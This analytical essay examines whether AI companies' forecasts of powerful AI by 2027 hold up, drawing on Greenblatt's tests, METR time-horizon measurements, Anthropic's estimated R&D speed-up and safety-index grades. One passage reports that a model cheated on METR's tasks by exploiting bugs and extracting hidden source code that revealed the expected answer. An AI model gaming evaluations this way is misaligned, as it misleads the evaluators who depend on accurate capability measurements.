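| "We expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Anthropic's website, March 2025 | No such AI by mid-2027 | Probably wrong |
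| Powerful AI "will be built during this Administration" | Anthropic's submission to the White House, March 2025 | No such AI by January 2029 | Open |
| AI that automates or dramatically speeds up top research teams, plausible "as soon as early 2027" | Anthropic's Roadmap, 2026 | Nothing, in practice | Partly borne out for AI research |

Outcomes can still favour one forecaster over another without refuting either. Suppose that in 2023 Anthropic had put the probability of human-level AI by 2033 at exactly 10%, and a sceptic had put it at 1%. If it arrives by then, Anthropic gave that outcome ten times the sceptic's probability. If it doesn't, the sceptic gave that outcome only 1.1 times Anthropic's probability (0.99 / 0.90).

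A company therefore risks very little by publishing a low-probability warning. The warning still deserves attention, because the argument for preparing early needs only a modest probability, but the company shouldn't get much credit for it before the event happens.

People may also disagree about whether a forecast event has happened. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes Brockman suggesting, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, that people might one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this model. Astra scored 99.9% on a set of unfamiliar puzzles called ARC-AGI-3, but only 62.7% with the neutral software that the puzzles' organisers use to compare companies. The organisers pointed out that closed puzzles don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

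Tests on ordinary work support the organisers' caution. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its overall capabilities index. That standard is presumably well below Anthropic's Nobel-level "powerful AI". Companies have stronger unreleased models, so Hong's result isn't quite conclusive.

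### Greenblatt's tests of the 2027 forecast

In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave outsiders a way to check Anthropic's forecast. He took powerful AI to mean a system that could do all or virtually all of AI research and development, the remote work in most scientific fields, and most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He would count the forecast as wrong if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027.

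Greenblatt wanted earlier evidence too, because learning in mid-2027 that the forecast had been right would leave no time to act on it. Anthropic had published almost no intermediate predictions, so he worked backwards from powerful AI arriving in March 2027. He compressed the trajectory in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, to about 60% of its length.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks that AI completes more often than not |
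|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | perhaps 1.3x | about 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | a day |
| June 2026 | almost 3x | two weeks |
| September 2026 | around 5x | many months |
| December 2026 | – | virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | virtually all AI research and development |

The task lengths are how long a decent engineer would need without special knowledge of the task. Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look like the March row. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, though he thought it would more likely than not arrive within ten years.

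Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, compared with his own 6%. If powerful AI fails to arrive, the result favours his forecast over Anthropic's by 0.94 / 0.50, or about 1.9 to 1. If it does arrive, the result favours Anthropic's by 0.50 / 0.06, or about 8 to 1. A failed forecast would therefore be only moderate evidence against Anthropic's judgment, and Greenblatt warned against reading too much into it.

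In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt judged that this hadn't come true. Anthropic's own figure for May 2026, eight months after that window ended, was "more than 80%". Greenblatt also thought the share of code was a poor measure, because AI can write most of the lines without making engineers much more productive.

### How long a task AI can finish

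METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Greenblatt calculated from METR's past trend that the time horizon would reach 16 hours by the end of 2026. In May, METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

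Sixteen hours is also the point above which METR considers its original tasks unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran into a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited bugs and used forbidden strategies at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR treated such cheating.

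METR has since rebuilt the measure. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results from harder tests. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgment. METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

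This weakness matters for the forecasts because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is vaguely defined or takes a long time to become clear. A system that can't choose directions well isn't yet the automated researcher in Greenblatt's February row.

OpenAI's data on its own research show progress on messier work. In a November update, OpenAI estimated that agents working alone succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

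These figures allow a rough estimate of the time horizon inside OpenAI. Suppose that the success rate *P* falls with task length *t* along an S-shaped curve,

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where *h* is the length at which agents succeed half the time and *β* is how steeply success falls off. With 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two ranges, *h* comes to about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months.

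Greenblatt's own forecast, an increase from 1.5 hours to a working day in 14 months, requires a doubling about every six months. The timeline he reconstructed for Anthropic requires one about every six weeks between October 2025 and June 2026. On this measure, OpenAI's progress has matched Greenblatt's more sceptical forecast. The absolute levels are harder to compare, because OpenAI's tasks aren't all engineering and Anthropic's internal models may be better.

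Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even this pace is misleading. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. The curve above shows similarly slow growth, with its 80% length rising only from about 13 to 16 minutes between March and October. That estimate is shaky because it is extrapolated well below the two-hour tasks in the data. But an agent that fails one time in five still needs someone to check its work, and on this evidence OpenAI's agents reach even that level of reliability only on short tasks.

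Naam's comparison also has a weakness, because researchers probably give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the measured success rate. OpenAI's breakdown by type of work is better evidence against imminent automation. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. In the reconstructed timeline, AI could usually write production-ready code of that kind for an unfamiliar chip by June.

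### How fast the models are improving

Measurements of the pace of progress give more support to the short forecasts. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

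The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. One explanation METR gave for the gap is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

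METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of it, mostly by assisting researchers rather than working alone. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

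Such reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size, framing and questions of the survey in Anthropic's February risk report. The LessWrong user wunan quoted a thread whose author suspected that staff had exaggerated earlier figures from Anthropic. Taken at face value, those figures would have put progress ahead of even Greenblatt's reconstructed timeline.

The 12-fold figure could still be consistent with a doubling of progress. Greenblatt estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, because engineering is one part of the work. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it has sped up progress by about 80%, which is close to Greenblatt's figure, though both are guesses.

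Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz puts METR's result several months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*, which Naam finds far too fast. Mowshowitz and Naam are measuring different things. AI can make a research team much faster by taking over hundreds of short tasks, even if it can rarely finish a long one by itself. Only Anthropic's forecast of full automation, not its forecast of a dramatic speed-up, requires AI to handle the long tasks.

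Anthropic said in September that, by its own index of automation, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, and Claude can lead supervised work without replacing the people who do it. An extrapolation from six months of data also can't show whether the last and hardest tasks will take much longer.

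### A threshold at two

Anthropic's remaining duties to delay depend partly on whether AI has doubled the speed of progress. In its public risk report in August, the company described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

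The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' November report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

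Anthropic could fairly answer that its policy requires a sustained doubling, which a year of benchmark scores isn't enough to establish. But that reading lets the company wait until the evidence is no longer in doubt. In 2025, by contrast, it switched on its ASL-3 protections because it couldn't rule out that a model needed them. On the day METR published its findings, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish promised a report in the coming weeks on the speed of progress and where the company stood against its policy, in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces.

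### What reviewers make of the companies' plans

Companies that say research may be about to speed up dramatically should have a plan for keeping control of the result. The latest attempt to grade those plans is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute collected public evidence and survey answers on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against an absolute standard, and the institute averaged their grades.

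The grades for the three companies with the highest overall scores come from the Future of Life Institute's summary.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | C | C |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |

The other six companies all received an F for existential safety, which covers planning for loss of control over advanced AI. The reviewers called the industry's constructive attempts "entirely inadequate". They also argued that "detection is not prevention", and so questioned the industry's reliance on interpretability and on reading models' reasoning.

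These grades are informed opinions, and the panel included prominent critics of the industry. Reviewers chose their own weights and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed. The cut-off also came before Anthropic's delay in November and before either company let in embedded evaluators. Still, the companies scored better on openness than on planning, as one would expect if they publish warnings more readily than they prepare for the dangers they describe.

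Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

The index also provides a rough base rate for the most demanding voluntary commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four highest-ranked companies, have all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if they approached a red line. Some now make the pledge conditional on what competitors do. These four cases are few and not independent, since each company that backs away makes it easier for the next. They are also weak evidence about less demanding promises, such as publishing a report, which companies have more often kept. Still, a reasonable starting assumption about any new promise to stop is that the company will probably soften it before it has to stop.

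Some of the companies' conduct fits the forecasts. OpenAI reported that the human effort its researchers put into safety and alignment, measured in documented workweeks, rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. Growth picked up significantly after the Hugging Face attack, so that incident seems to explain at least part of the increase. The figure also leaves out compute, which the 2023 pledge was about. The median researcher's daily use of AI agents, valued at the prices customers pay, rose by 62% in the month to October.

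### Whether short timelines are promotion

When Amodei called for a slowdown, Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to go public. One could take this suspicion further than Karpf did and apply it to the forecasts. A company that says its products will soon be as capable as a country of geniuses gives investors a reason to buy shares and researchers a reason to join, and it can name another date if the first one passes.

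The companies have given grounds for this suspicion. Greenblatt found it strange that Anthropic stated the date more firmly on its website in March 2025 than in the submission the website was announcing. Brockman made his remark about AGI at a product launch. The index's reviewers thought that public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial behavior and legislative goals.

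A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a forecast false. The best evidence that Anthropic wasn't exaggerating is that METR looked inside the company and found faster progress than it had admitted. Anthropic also described a figure of 1.97 as "not yet" two, which a company talking up its technology before selling shares would have rounded up.

This defence answers the charge of promotion, but Anthropic also had a reason to understate the number in a risk report, where a higher one could have obliged it to delay. The company may have been candid both times, since its private estimate was just below two. An outsider should still expect companies to lean towards high numbers when addressing investors and low ones when a number would bind them.

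The reply is also limited because METR examined only one company, and its findings cover the past year rather than when powerful AI will arrive. Anthropic's redactions, which McCandlish defended partly on commercial grounds, make the findings hard to check.

### How to tell a sincere forecast from a promotional one

Costly action is the usual test of sincerity, but the cost has to be of the right size. Suppose a safety measure costs a company *c* and brings it *B* in reputation, investment and recruits. It also brings a safety benefit *V*, which the company counts only if it believes its own forecast. The measure separates sincere companies from promotional ones only if

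$$B < c < B + V.$$

If *c* is smaller than *B*, a company would take the measure for the publicity alone. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research may well be such a measure. The six-week training delay is less likely to be one, because rivals are only months behind. Anthropic announced the delay on 30 November, after the flotation, so a sceptic can reply that investors had already paid. But Amodei had made his call in September, before the sale, and the delay would still hurt the company if it worried the new shareholders.

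OpenAI's 20% pledge would have passed this test if the company had kept it. The reported refusals suggest that once the publicity was over, OpenAI's leaders valued the compute more than the safety benefit.

Individuals can also make financial sacrifices. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September warning that AI could kill everyone, has pledged to donate his equity, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195*. His pledge is good evidence of what he believes about the danger, but weaker evidence of when the company's leaders expect superintelligence.

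Internal documents would be more direct evidence. Pachocki said that OpenAI planned around its dates for automated research, so its budgets and hiring plans should reflect those dates. Anthropic gave METR forecasts of a future model's results. If it published such forecasts after releasing the model, anyone could compare what the company expected with what it had told the public. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would obtain the same material without the company's consent.

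The last test is whether a company moves its forecast later as well as earlier, and says so. Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI moved back by about 17 months between October 2024 and June 2026. A forecaster can honestly push back a date. His later statement was also more confident, because it called such AI likely if the scaling laws held. But in November 2025, Greenblatt found no public sign that Anthropic had lengthened its timeline. OpenAI also moved its outer limit from about 2030 to 2035 without an explanation.

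Greenblatt's own article sets a better example because he wrote down in advance how he would change his mind. If AI had tripled engineers' speed and was finishing multi-week tasks by June 2026, he would have raised his estimate for powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to 15%. If the year went as he expected, he would move his forecast slightly later. He asked Anthropic to publish intermediate predictions and to admit it was wrong if powerful AI hasn't arrived by July 2027, the month OpenAI's four-year deadline runs out.
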